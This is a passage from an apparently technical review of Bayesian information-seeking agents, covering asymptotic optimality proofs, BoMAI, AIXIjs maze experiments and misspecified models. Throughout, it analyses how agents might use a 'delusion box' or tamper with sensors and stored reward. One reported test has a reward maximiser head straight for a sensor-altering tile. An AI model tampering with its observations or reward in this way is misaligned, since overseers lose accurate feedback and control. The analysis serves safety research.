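The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1 by allowing at most 1/2 for a one-step expedition, 1/12 for each two-step one and 1/36 for each three-step one. Inq doesn't commit to an expedition when it starts, so it has to choose to continue at every step. It therefore completes a given three-step expedition with a probability of at most (1/36)³, about 1 in 47,000, unless other plans prescribe the same actions.

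If η is 1 per bit, Inq starts a one-step expedition 5% of the time when it expects to gain 0.05 bits, and 0.05% of the time when it expects to gain 0.0005 bits. Exploration becomes rarer as the expected gain shrinks, but there is no cut-off below which it stops. This lets Inq be strongly asymptotically optimal, which no deterministic policy can be in the class of all computable environments. The proof requires that the true environment is in the model class, that the agent's initial uncertainty is finite, and that the agent does not become more and more farsighted.

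Inq measures what it has learned by how far its new beliefs are from its old ones. The expected gain is the same as for the KL agent, but the realised gain cannot be negative. In the earlier coin example, the tail that returned the agent's weights to ½ each had a realised gain of −0.53 bits, but by Inq's measure the gain is 0.74 bits. So if a belief swung back and forth, anyone monitoring Inq's realised gains would record continual learning.

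*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* also points out that Inq is not computable, and that no computable policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Inq would be computable for smaller classes, such as finite ones. A designer who wants the strong guarantee on a real machine therefore has to use a smaller class, and loses the assurance that the true environment is among the hypotheses.

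### What these guarantees imply for the delusion box

Both BayesExp and Inq seek information for the sake of reward, and their guarantees are about reward. Ring and Orseau's delusion box can show the maximum reward at every step, so an agent whose value converges to the best achievable value will end up using the box or something just as good. Asymptotic optimality therefore makes self-delusion more likely for these agents. Seeking information helps them find the box, and once there is little left to learn, they act to maximise reward.

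Thorough exploration can also put the observation channel at risk. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. The agent has this ability if it keeps finding itself in a recognisable situation from which some computable policy would bring the event about within a fixed number of steps and with at least some fixed probability. They had the agent's own destruction in mind, but the event could also be the agent permanently jamming its sensors.

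The theorem assumes that the agent can never secure nearly maximal reward forever, but a working delusion box would let it do so. Cohen and colleagues note that the conclusion holds even without this assumption for all existing asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq. A pure information seeker would avoid jamming its sensors only if it could foresee the result, as with any other trap.

A related design addresses agent-controlled input more directly. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent called BoMAI, which works for reward in a sealed room with a human operator. It explores by letting a human mentor choose the actions for an episode, with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain. They prove that the expected sum of the squared exploration probabilities over all episodes is at most

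η × (initial uncertainty) / (w(mentor's policy) × w(μ)).

Exploration must therefore die out, but the bound is too large to usefully predict when. If the mentor's policy and the true world each start with a weight of 2^−100 and the agent starts with 200 bits of uncertainty, the bound allows more than 10⁶² episodes of pure exploration.

BoMAI might learn either of two kinds of world model. In one, the reward is whatever the operator enters, and in the other, it is whatever the computer's memory contains. Both make the same predictions as long as nobody tampers with the memory, so accurate prediction cannot tell them apart. To deal with this, Cohen and colleagues give less prior weight to models that need more memory to simulate an episode, and they assume that the dangerous models do need more. An information seeker with both models in its class would expect to learn something by tampering,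 because the models predict different results afterward.

### Agents with a learned model of dynamics

There are also guarantees for agents that could run today, but they assume a much narrower world. Engineers often use Gaussian processes to learn how a physical system moves. For each state and action, such a model predicts the next state as a bell curve and splits its variance into a part σ² that comes from not knowing the dynamics and a part s² that comes from noise. The expected gain from a measurement is then

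½ log (1 + σ²/s²).

If the two variances start equal, the first measurement is worth 0.5 bits. After a hundred measurements at the same point, another is worth about 0.007 bits.

Sukhija, Treven, Sancaktar and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, built an algorithm called OPAX that plans for this kind of gain. Because it does not know the dynamics, it plans as if the most favourable dynamics compatible with its data were true. For Gaussian-process models, they proved that uncertainty about the dynamics converges to zero and bounded how fast. They assume that the dynamics are smooth in a specific sense and that the noise follows a bell curve. They also assume that the agent sees the true state of the system at every step, which rules out a delusion box.

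In a Gaussian process with fixed settings, σ² depends only on where the agent has measured, not on what it saw there. This would help against fabricated input, because a random screen cannot keep the expected gain high by producing surprising values. But if the random pattern were part of the state, each new pattern would be a place the agent had not measured, and the screen might hold the agent's attention for a long time.

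| Agent | Model class | What the theorem bounds | Observations the agent controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesExp, limit-computable version | All computable stochastic environments | Average loss of reward tends to 0 | No separate treatment; a reward from the box counts in full |
| Inq | Any countable class that contains the truth, with finite initial uncertainty | Loss of reward tends to 0 with probability 1 | No separate treatment; a reward from the box counts in full |
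| BoMAI | World models with limited memory per episode, plus possible mentor policies | Total exploration; reward is eventually at least the mentor's | Covers tampering with the stored reward, given an extra assumption about memory |
| OPAX | Smooth dynamics with bell-curve noise | Uncertainty about the dynamics tends to 0 at a known rate | Excluded, because the agent sees the true state |

### What are idealised results worth?

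Researchers disagree somewhat about how much we can learn from an incomputable agent. Leike and Hutter consider a theoretical answer to the problem of learning useless if no ordinary machine can approximate it, so they require any ideal model to be at least limit computable. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter are less strict. They call BoMAI "wildly intractable" but compare it to minimax, the exhaustive search procedure for games such as chess. Minimax is also impractical, yet it is hard to imagine anyone inventing the game-playing program AlphaZero without it. They hope designers will be able to transfer BoMAI's safety features to practical systems, but add that this would take "proper analysis and justification".

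Approximations can fail in ways the ideal agent does not. AIXItl is a computable approximation to AIXI that searches for proofs of how well each policy will do and follows the policy with the best proven value. Leike's thesis constructs a prior under which the necessary proofs do not exist and AIXItl takes no action. AIXI avoids this problem because it does not rely on proofs.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* distinguishes idealised assumptions by how badly an algorithm can fail when they are false. An algorithm designed for bell-curve noise often does only slightly worse when the noise has another shape, but one designed as if every mistake were reversible may fail catastrophically when it makes a mistake it can't undo.

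For the delusion box, the assumption of unlimited computing power seems to belong to the first kind as long as there is a lot to learn. If an approximate information seeker misjudges the gain from each option by at most δ, it will still prefer the world to the box whenever the world offers more than 2δ, because even the worst combination of errors cannot reverse the order. With a δ of 0.05 bits, an agent with 2 bits to gain is safe by a wide margin. When less than 0.1 bits remain, errors such as overestimating what the box offers can make the agent choose it.

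## What happened when small Bayesian knowledge seekers were built and run?

Aslanides and colleagues ran the Square, Shannon and KL agents in small mazes. The KL agent explored more than the other two, and it ignored a source of random percepts where both of them got stuck. But none of the agents could program its own observations, so the experiments tested how the agents respond to noise, not whether they resist the delusion box. The experiments also show that approximate planning causes problems that the ideal agents do not have.

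The experiments rely on a search method from MC-AIXI-CTW, the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI, which Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) presented in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. MC-AIXI-CTW replaces AIXI's mixture of all programs with a mixture of context trees, and AIXI's exact planning with a search through randomly simulated futures.

### Predicting with context trees

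MC-AIXI-CTW encodes its history as a string of bits and predicts the next percept one bit at a time. Each of its hypotheses is a prediction suffix tree, a rule that predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. For example, a tree might predict that the next bit is 1 with probability 0.1 if the last bit was 1, 0.3 if the last bit was 0 and the one before it was 1, and 0.5 if both were 0.

The agent learns these probabilities by counting. If a context has been followed by *a* zeros and *b* ones so far, the agent estimates the probability that the next bit is a one as (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1). After one zero and three ones, the estimate is 3.5/5 = 0.7.

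Smaller trees start with more weight, just as shorter programs do in AIXI. There are already 458,330 different trees that look back at most five bits, and the agent looks back between 32 and 96, so it could never go through them one at a time. Context tree weighting (the CTW in the name) stores the counts in one large tree instead and combines them from the bottom up:

P(node) = ½ × P(from this node's own counts) + ½ × P(left branch) × P(right branch)

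The result at the top is exactly the prediction of the whole mixture, and computing it takes time proportional only to the depth of the tree. Bayesian updating therefore remains exact, which was one premise of the argument for the information seeker, but the agent uses a smaller model class. Veness and colleagues show that its predictions converge to the truth if the next percept depends only on a fixed number of recent steps, the rule that generates it never changes, and the trees look back far enough.

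### Planning by simulation

The search method is called ρUCT (rho-UCT). It repeatedly simulates a possible future by choosing an action, drawing a percept from the agent's own model, choosing another action and so on until it has looked m steps ahead. At a point h in a simulated future, it first tries every action once. After that it chooses the action a with the highest value of

V̂(ha) / (m(β − α)) + C × √(log T(h) / T(ha)).

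V̂(ha) is the average total reward in the simulations that took action a at this point. Each individual reward lies between α and β, so dividing by m(β − α) puts the averages on a scale of fixed length. T(h) is the number of simulations that have reached this point, T(ha) is the number that then took action a, and C is a constant.

The second term is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried. Suppose 100 simulations have reached a point, C is 1, and the search has tried one action 80 times with a scaled average of 0.6 and another 20 times with an average of 0.5. The bonuses are 0.24 and 0.48, so the search tries the second action next, even though its average is lower. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average. As the number of simulations grows, V̂ converges to the value of the best plan over the next m steps under the agent's model.

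Aslanides stresses that the search must also simulate changes in the agent's beliefs. Within each simulation, the agent uses the imagined percepts to update its weights, then restores the original weights afterward. An information seeker calculates an action's value from these imagined updates.

Veness and colleagues tested MC-AIXI-CTW on nine small problems, including mazes, noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a simplified Pac-Man, and scored it on reward in all nine. The agent came close to the best possible score on the eight problems for which they list the resources it needed, though some of these took a lot of computation. In a problem where it has to listen for a tiger before choosing a door, it needed 25,000 simulations and about 11 seconds per step.

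In a harder version of the tiger problem, the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and can open a door only after standing up. With ρUCT, it earned an average reward of 3.97 per step. With the same learned model and number of simulations, a simpler planner that compared only first actions and then acted at random in its simulations earned −0.97. The agent needed a good planner as well as good predictions because it had to gather information several steps before it could use it.

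The agent also needed help with exploration. In theory, a Bayesian planner explores whenever the later benefits justify it, but ρUCT includes only benefits within its horizon. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent act at random at least 90% of the time at the start of learning, and less often as it gained experience.

### Knowledge seekers in a maze

Aslanides and colleagues used AIXIjs, software that runs in a web browser. Its standard world is a 10 by 10 grid of empty tiles and walls. At each step, the agent can move in one of four directions or stay where it is, and it observes which of the neighbouring tiles are walls. One tile is a dispenser, which gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spends there. The dispenser looks like an empty tile, so the agent can identify it only by receiving a reward, which knowledge seekers use only as evidence.

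The agents plan with ρUCT, using 600 simulations per decision, a horizon of six steps and a discount factor of 0.99 per step. The thesis reports results after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs per agent in the same maze. Its score for knowledge seekers is the share of reachable tiles that the agent visited.

Each agent used one of two model classes. In the first, the agent knows the whole maze and the payout probability and is uncertain only about the dispenser's location. It has one hypothesis for each possible location, so it has at most 100 hypotheses and less than 7 bits to learn. Each step on a tile without a payout cuts that tile's weight relative to the others to a quarter of its previous value. Four such steps reduce it to 0.4% of its original value but don't rule the tile out.

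In the second model class, the agent has to learn the map as well. Listing every possible map is impractical, since even a 6 by 6 grid with two types of tile has about 70 billion. Instead, the agent keeps separate counts for each tile, using a standard statistical model called a Dirichlet distribution. It recognises walls as soon as it sees them, but it never becomes certain that a tile is not a dispenser. After n visits without a reward, it assigns a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) to the tile being empty.

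The table shows the average percentage of reachable tiles visited, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Agent | Dispenser location only | Separate counts for each tile |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

The KL agent did best in both cases. With separate counts, its lead over the Square agent is more than ten times the standard error of the difference, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. With location only, the lead is a little over two standard errors, which is weaker evidence. Every run used the same maze, so the figures don't show how much the lead would vary between mazes.

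The share of tiles visited is also an imperfect measure of learning. When the agent is uncertain only about the dispenser's location, a single payout rules out every other location. The KL agent then has nothing left to learn, so every action is worth zero to it, and it moves at random because AIXIjs breaks ties randomly. A low score may therefore mean that the agent was lucky and learned everything early. Aslanides attributes at least part of the KL agent's lead in this case to the random walk, which sometimes takes it onto new tiles.

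The Square and Shannon agents stay on the dispenser once they have found it. Even when its location is certain, its payouts are still random, and they are the only unpredictable thing left in the maze. The Shannon agent gets 0.81 bits per step there and nothing anywhere else. The same preference makes it flip a coin whose bias it already knows, but in the maze the preference appeared even though nobody had deliberately added a source of noise.

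With separate counts, the KL agent learns nothing about the other tiles when it finds the dispenser, so it has a reason to move on. After 100 steps, it had visited over 90% of the maze on average. In one run that Aslanides and colleagues illustrate, it found the dispenser early and left it, and at step 440 it was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited.

### Hooked on Noise

In the demonstration "Hooked on Noise", Aslanides placed a noise tile next to the agent's starting position. The tile produced uniformly random percepts from a set so large that each one was less probable than anything the agent expected to see while exploring. The Square and Shannon agents stopped exploring and watched the tile constantly, while the KL agent explored as usual.

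A much weaker source of noise would probably have been enough to keep the Shannon agent from exploring. Suppose an agent knows the maze, and the dispenser is equally likely to be on any of 50 unvisited tiles. Each new tile has a 0.75/50, or 1.5%, chance of a payout, so stepping onto one is worth about 0.11 bits to the Shannon agent and 0.10 bits to the KL agent. A tile that showed a new fair coin flip at each step would be worth 1 bit per step to the Shannon agent, about nine times as much as exploring, and nothing to the KL agent.

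The demonstration confirms the formulas' predictions, but in an easy case for the KL agent. When the hypotheses differ only in the location of the dispenser, they all describe the tile in the same way, so watching it cannot change the agent's beliefs. An agent that did not know whether the percepts were random or followed a hidden pattern would have good reason to watch for a while. How soon it stopped would depend on which patterns its model class contained.

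### What the approximations changed

The Square and Shannon agents behaved almost identically when only the dispenser's location was unknown. With separate counts for each tile, the Square agent visited 87% of the maze and the Shannon agent 73%. Aslanides suspects that the search algorithm, ρUCT, caused this difference. ρUCT has to divide its value estimates by m(β − α), where β is the maximum utility, but the Shannon utility has no upper limit, so no value of β is correct. If the programmer sets β too low, one very improbable percept can dominate the estimates. If β is too high, all the scaled values are close to zero and the bonus for rarely tried actions dominates.

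Aslanides chose a β of 1,000 bits, which corresponds to a percept with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. If α is zero and one action is worth 1 bit per step more than another, their scaled values differ by only 0.001. When C is 1 and the search has tried each of five actions 120 times, the bonus is about 0.23. This is so much larger than the difference in value that the search will keep trying all the actions almost equally often instead of concentrating on good ones. The Square and KL utilities don't have this problem, because the Square utility lies between −1 and 0 and the KL agent can't gain more bits from any percept than it was uncertain about at the start.

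The short horizon affects all three agents. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next six steps carry only about 6% of the total weight the agent gives to the future. Looking further ahead takes much more computation, because five actions allow 15,625 sequences over six steps and almost ten million over ten. Aslanides tested an agent that knew the true environment and found that a longer horizon alone made little difference, since the search would also need exponentially more simulations.

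A short planning horizon can make an information seeker indifferent between options when the ideal agent would prefer one. An agent that looks six steps ahead is indifferent between the world and the delusion box as soon as there is nothing to learn within six steps, even if the rest of the world is unknown. A similar failure occurred in AIXIjs with an agent that uses Thompson sampling, which picks one hypothesis at random and acts on it for a while. When the sampled hypothesis placed the dispenser beyond the planning horizon, the agent did nothing useful.

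Random simulation adds its own errors, which can favour the box. If the agent knows the box's program, every simulated use of the box has a realised gain of exactly zero, so the estimate is always right. Estimates for real observations vary. In the earlier example, a coin lands heads either nine times in ten or one time in ten, and the agent has seen one head. Another flip has an expected gain of 0.21 bits, but a simulated tail has a realised gain of −0.53 bits. If the agent simulates the flip only three times, the average gain has about a 9% chance of being negative, which makes the box look better. With 100 simulations this practically never happens. The risk is therefore greatest deep in the search, where the agent has few simulations for each action.

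The KL agent in AIXIjs also differs from KL-KSA in how it measures information. To save time, Aslanides scores each simulated step by −Ent(w after e), leaving out the entropy before the step. He argues that this does not change the agent's choices, because its current entropy is the same for every plan. That is correct for a single step, but if the search adds up the scores over six steps, information gained in the first step counts six times and information gained in the last step counts once. A plan that gains 1 bit in the first step then scores 6 points, while a plan that gains 2 bits in the fifth step scores 4. This makes the agent more impatient but does not make noise attractive, since noise leaves the entropy unchanged. It may also help against the procrastination that can affect Ring and Orseau's agent.

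With separate counts for each tile, the true entropy of the agent's beliefs would take too long to compute. The agent instead takes each tile's estimated probability of being a dispenser, rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, and uses the entropy of the result. The proof that expected information gain is never negative does not apply to this substitute. In a world with only two tiles, one never visited and one visited eight times without a payout, the estimated probabilities are ½ and 1/10. Visiting the new tile has a true expected gain of 0.28 bits, but by the substitute measure the agent expects to lose 0.02 bits. It would rather have a delusion box print zeros, since it expects to lose nothing that way. In the actual experiments, the KL agent still visited almost the whole maze, so the substitute evidently worked well enough there.

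The choice of model class mattered about as much as the choice of utility function. The KL agent's score rose from 77% with location only to 99% with separate counts, which gave it more to learn. The Square agent with separate counts also did better than the KL agent with location only. The reports differ on how the same change affected a reward-maximising agent. According to the thesis, it earned considerably less reward with separate counts, while Aslanides and colleagues write that it performed significantly better.

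Another unexplained result is that, with location only, both entropy seekers earned more reward than the agent trying to maximise it. This is partly because the dispenser is the only source of both noise and reward, so the entropy seekers stay there. But a Bayesian agent that maximises reward should do at least as well with the same beliefs. Aslanides considered a quirk of the search or a programming error as explanations, found neither very plausible and left the question open. Giving the reward maximiser 2,000 simulations instead of 600 did not remove the difference. The large differences between the knowledge seekers fit the theory well, but it would be unwise to rely on the exact percentages.

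### Tests that are missing

In "Hooked on Noise", the random percepts come from a tile in the world. The agent can approach or leave the tile but, unlike with a delusion box, it cannot control what the tile shows. The experiment therefore tests only one part of the argument about the box, the claim that an information seeker does not value randomness for its own sake.

AIXIjs does include a test of tampering. One tile lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every reward it sees afterwards is the largest number the program allows, about 10¹⁶. Once the agent is within six steps of this tile, it stops looking for the dispenser and heads straight for the tile. Aslanides reports this result only for a reward maximiser. An information seeker that understood the tile should avoid it at least until it had found the dispenser, because payouts are its only evidence of the dispenser's location.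 Checking this would be a simple test of resistance to self-delusion, and most of the software already exists.

The abstract of the paper by Orseau and his co-authors that introduced KL-KSA mentions a variety of toy experiments, but not whether the agent controlled its observations in any of them. A search for experiments up to October 2026 found none in which a Bayesian knowledge seeker could program its own observations, and no knowledge seeker that used context trees or a later approximation of AIXI.

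Aslanides did not use context trees in his demonstrations because they would have learned too slowly, and he left a context-tree version for future work. Such a version would be easier to build for the Shannon agent than for the KL agent, but the Shannon agent is the one that noise can capture. The Shannon utility needs only the mixture's probability for a percept, which context tree weighting gives directly. The KL utility needs the entropy of the agent's beliefs about the individual trees, which depends on weights that the method doesn't provide.

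All the AIXIjs results also come from worlds that the hypotheses were designed to fit. When only the dispenser's location was unknown, the agent's hypotheses always included the true maze. The version with separate counts assumes a fixed grid, four types of tile and an agent that always knows its own position. Aslanides made these assumptions so that the agents could learn within about a hundred steps, and he knew of no general way to build a model class that is both broad and quick to learn.

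## What happens when the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses?

An information seeker whose hypotheses are all wrong may keep returning to a question that no amount of data will settle, or it may accept a wrong answer and stop investigating. The AIXIjs experiments could not show either failure because the agent's hypotheses fitted the maze.

### Where the belief goes

Bayes' rule works the same way when every hypothesis is false, because it only compares the hypotheses with each other. In the long run, their posterior weights depend on how far each hypothesis ν is from the true environment μ, measured by the divergence KL(μ‖ν).

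Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads with probability 0.4 or 0.6, and the true probability is 0.55. The distance from the truth is 0.066 bits for the first hypothesis and 0.007 bits for the second. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 1,000 tosses with 550 heads, the odds are about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of 0.6, the closer of the two false hypotheses.

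Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the weight concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. If there are several such hypotheses, the belief need not converge. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the concentration result to very rich model classes, given conditions on the size of the class and the initial weights.

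When an agent chooses its own observations, which hypotheses are closest to the true world also depends on its actions. According to *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), the agent's belief concentrates on the hypotheses that are closest given how often it has taken each action.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

If the coin is fair, 0.4 and 0.6 are equally far from the truth. The agent starts with a weight of ½ on each. When heads are ahead by k, the odds in favour of 0.6 are 1.5ᵏ. The logarithm of the odds follows a symmetric random walk, moving up or down by the same amount with equal probability at each toss. The agent therefore returns to even odds infinitely often, as it did with the nine-to-one hypotheses earlier.

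At even odds, the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.5. The expected gain from the next toss is then 0.029 bits, which is 1 bit minus the entropy of a coin with a known bias of 0.6. The table compares the agent's forecast with the average result when the coin is fair.

| Heads ahead by | Weight of 0.6 | Expected gain | Average realised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.029 bits | 0.029 bits |
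| 2 | 0.69 | 0.025 bits | 0.017 bits |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.012 bits | −0.007 bits |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.002 bits | −0.006 bits |

The agent's forecast is correct when it gives its hypotheses even odds. Once it leans towards 0.6, it expects more heads than a fair coin produces. It then sees more tails than it expected, which pushes its belief back towards even odds, and it loses certainty it had gained.

Over 10,000 tosses, the walk is at even odds about 80 times on average, and slightly less often at each nearby value. Multiplying the average number of visits to each value by the expected gain there and summing gives about 22 bits. The question holds only 1 bit, and the average realised gain over those tosses is 0.95 bits. After a million tosses, the expected gains add up to about 228 bits, while the realised total is still below 1. The expected total grows with the square root of the number of tosses.

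The agent is also usually very confident. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, work through the same example with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. They find that after n tosses, there is a probability of at least 0.32 that one of the two equally bad hypotheses has a weight of about 2^(−√n/2) or less. For 10,000 tosses, that is 2⁻⁵⁰. The agent can't anticipate that such confidence will later collapse. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) points out that a Bayesian agent is certain its beliefs will converge, but they may not if its prior leaves out the truth.

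Whether the agent keeps tossing the coin depends on what else it can do. When heads are ahead by ten, the agent expects to gain only 0.002 bits from another toss, and it will leave for anything more informative. But if it understands the rest of its world correctly, the total gain it can expect there is finite, and what remains shrinks towards zero. The expected gain from a toss is always above zero, so it eventually exceeds what the agent expects from anything else, and the agent returns to the coin.

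*Active Learning with a Misspecified Prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) reports a related effect in agents that work for a payoff. The agent again has two hypotheses. In an example with three actions, a short-sighted agent's beliefs converge but a sufficiently patient agent's do not, because the patient agent has more reason to gather information, which keeps its beliefs changing.

Adding the hypothesis that heads has probability 0.5 solves the coin problem. With a weight of ⅓ on each of the three hypotheses, the agent expects to gain 0.019 bits from the first toss. If heads and tails are level after 100 tosses, the two wrong hypotheses together hold 21% of the weight, and the agent expects 0.006 bits from the next toss. If they are level after 1,000 tosses, it expects less than a ten-billionth of a bit, while the agent that lacks the third hypothesis still expects 0.029 bits.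 However long the agent tosses, it initially expects to gain at most 1.58 bits in total, which is its initial uncertainty. Because it gave the true hypothesis a weight of ⅓, the sum of its expected gains, averaged over the possible sequences of tosses of the real coin, is at most three times that, or 4.75 bits.

### Would a more cautious update help?

Statisticians have studied misspecification mainly because it spoils predictions. Grünwald and van Ommen simulated data in which each point depends on a fair coin flip. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1 and y is noise around zero. On tails, both are exactly zero. The hypotheses are polynomial curves of different degrees, and each assumes equally large noise at every x. The best hypothesis is a flat line, but the weight moved to complicated curves that predicted badly. In a similar experiment with up to 50 input variables, the time-averaged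 squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis until the agent had seen about 100 points. Allowing more variables delayed the recovery.

The exact zeros cause the problem because a Bayesian predictor that mixes many complicated curves becomes very confident at x = 0, where the points have no noise. It then assigns such high probability to the data there that its errors elsewhere barely affect its overall score. The mixture can therefore outperform every single hypothesis even though the hypotheses in it are poor. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that the usual belief that Bayesian updating ends up near the closest hypothesis fails even in fairly simple problems. They show this with artificial data and leave open how often it happens with real data.

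Their repair is to weaken the update with a learning rate η between 0 and 1:

new w(ν) ∝ w(ν) × ν(e)^η.

A learning rate η of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and at an η of 0 the agent never learns. The SafeBayes algorithm tries several rates on the data. For each rate, it calculates the average loss at each next data point when the prediction comes from a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current beliefs. It then adds up these losses and keeps the rate with the lowest total. Using a single hypothesis removes the advantage of mixing the predictions of several. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well.

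This repair does little to help the information seeker with its coin. With an η of 0.4, the agent expects to gain less information from each toss while its belief is near even odds, but the belief also takes longer to move away from even odds. The expected gains over 10,000 tosses still add up to about 19 bits.

An even more cautious update can make things worse. At each step, the agent in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) moves only a fraction of the way to the Bayesian answer, and that fraction shrinks over time. Its weights approach the mixture of hypotheses that predicts best. With the fair coin, the weights approach ½ each, and the agent's predictions approach the true probabilities. But if it values tosses with the usual formula for expected information gain, it then still expects to gain 0.029 bits from each toss, or about 290 bits over 10,000 tosses.

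In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) change both how an experimenter values an experiment and how it updates. They warn that expected gain may favour experiments that look informative under the assumed model but turn out not to be. In their version, an imaginary opponent may alter the model within a fixed limit, and the experimenter maximises its expected gain under the worst such alteration. The worst case depends on a number α between 0 and 1, which also acts as the learning rate. With an α of ½, a toss at even odds is worth 0.015 bits instead of 0.029, while the lamp in the earlier four-worlds example keeps its full value of 1 bit. The method thus moves an agent away from noisy questions and towards clear-cut ones, but the coin still has a positive value whenever the odds are even. The experimenter must also choose α before seeing any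 data.

An agent could watch for these false expectations by adding up its expected gains over time. By its own beliefs, the total should be no more than 1 bit on average, so it gives a total of 22 bits a probability of at most 1 in 22. Grünwald and van Ommen use a similar signal, adding up over time how much worse a randomly drawn hypothesis predicts than the mixture does. They prove that, for a broad group of model classes, a Bayesian expects this total to grow very slowly. In the fair-coin example, however, it grows like the square root of the number of tosses.

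### Premature loss of curiosity

The coin with a true bias of 0.55 leads to the opposite failure. The expected gains add up to about 2.3 bits on average, more than the agent's initial uncertainty, and then stop. The agent becomes practically certain that the bias is 0.6, so it has no reason to toss the coin again and continues to overestimate the chance of heads.

An information seeker can even miss an error that one observation would make obvious. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, prove this for two experiments with bell-curve noise. In the agent's model, the first experiment measures an unknown quantity θ and the second averages zero. The agent is right about the first experiment, but the second actually averages some other number Δ. However many times the agent has measured θ, it expects to learn a little more from another measurement. It expects to learn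 nothing from the second experiment, because its prediction for that experiment is the same for every value of θ. The agent therefore repeats the first experiment forever and never sees Δ. The proof covers an agent that looks one step ahead, but planning further ahead would not help, since the agent would still expect to learn nothing from the second experiment.

This agent never stops seeking information, but only about questions on which the hypotheses in its model class disagree. The size of Δ makes no difference. The proof that KL-KSA learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take fails here because the agent assigns no weight to the true environment.

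Ma and colleagues propose a method that can reject a whole model class. It compares the class's best-fitting hypothesis with an alternative whose predictions are fixed before each observation. The method rejects its first class when the alternative has given the data at least 40 times the probability that the best-fitting hypothesis gives. The probability of ever rejecting that class wrongly is at most 2.5%. In the fair-coin example, with 0.5 as the alternative, the method would reject the class after about 180 tosses if half were heads.

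The method also looks for experiments whose results would be hard to explain with the current class. Ma and colleagues tested it on 400 simulated systems in which the initial model might lack a mechanism, such as an outside force or a dependence on the past. With at most 32 experiments per system, it identified the full mechanism in 89.5% of cases. The rate was 58% for a method that chose the experiments on which its candidate models disagreed most, which is similar to seeking expected gain, and 47% for one that spread the experiments evenly.

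In another 200 systems, the method could not express the missing mechanism. It correctly reported that its library was insufficient in 88% of these cases and accepted a wrong model in 5.5%. It can therefore often detect that all its hypotheses are wrong, but it cannot invent a suitable new kind. It is also not a pure information seeker, because it chooses experiments partly to cover the available range, whatever the current model predicts.

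### A delusion box that no hypothesis describes

Either failure could occur with a delusion box, depending on what the box shows. The earlier argument that a box with a known program is worth nothing applies only if the agent's hypotheses include the box.

Suppose an agent wants to know whether a lamp is on. It believes that its sensor is right nine times in ten and does not know that a box can replace the sensor's reading. The lamp is on, but the box runs a program that always prints "off". After five readings, the agent considers it 59,049 times more likely that the lamp is off than that it is on, and it expects another reading to give it less than 0.0001 bits of information. It loses interest in the lamp, although none of its readings came from the lamp. None of its hypotheses connects the reading to the program, so it sees no difference between leaving the box on and switching it off.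 This is not self-delusion in the strict sense, because the agent did not choose fabricated observations for their score, but it no longer has a reason to avoid them.

A varied output can attract the agent instead. Suppose the agent knows that its programs affect the screen but treats each program as a coin with an unknown bias of either 0.4 or 0.6. One program alternates between heads and tails. The agent's belief about this program alternates between even odds and the odds after one extra head, so it expects to gain 0.028 or 0.029 bits from each use. Over 10,000 steps, these expected gains total about 285 bits, far more than they would with a fair coin. The agent prefers the box whenever it expects less than 0.028 bits per step from the world. This is self-delusion by the definition used here, and the KL utility does not prevent it.

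The agent seems more likely to lose interest in any particular program than to stay undecided about it, since most outputs will fit one hypothesis better than the others. But an agent that can try many programs will drop those that have become boring and keep those that leave it undecided. It is therefore more likely to end up with a program that holds its interest than if it chose programs at random.

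### Is an agent smaller than its world always misspecified?

Demski and Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that an agent inside its world cannot hold a complete model of that world. The world contains the agent, so a complete model would have to include a complete model of the agent, which the agent has no room to store. AIXI avoids the problem only by being much larger than the worlds it considers.

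Recent work on continual learning makes a similar claim, called the big world hypothesis, that the world is bigger than the agent. Many researchers model this by limiting an agent's memory or computing time. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead derive the limit from the agent being part of the world. Their world is a computer that can run any algorithm through simple local rules. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell turns on or off according to its eight neighbours. The agent is a finite pattern in this world, so it is smaller than its surroundings however large a designer makes it.

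Lewandowski and colleagues reward such an agent for complex behaviour that it can still predict from its past experience. They show that any agent that stops learning scores lower on this measure than it could. By contrast, an information seeker with a fixed model class may lose its incentive to explore while its world still has plenty to discover.

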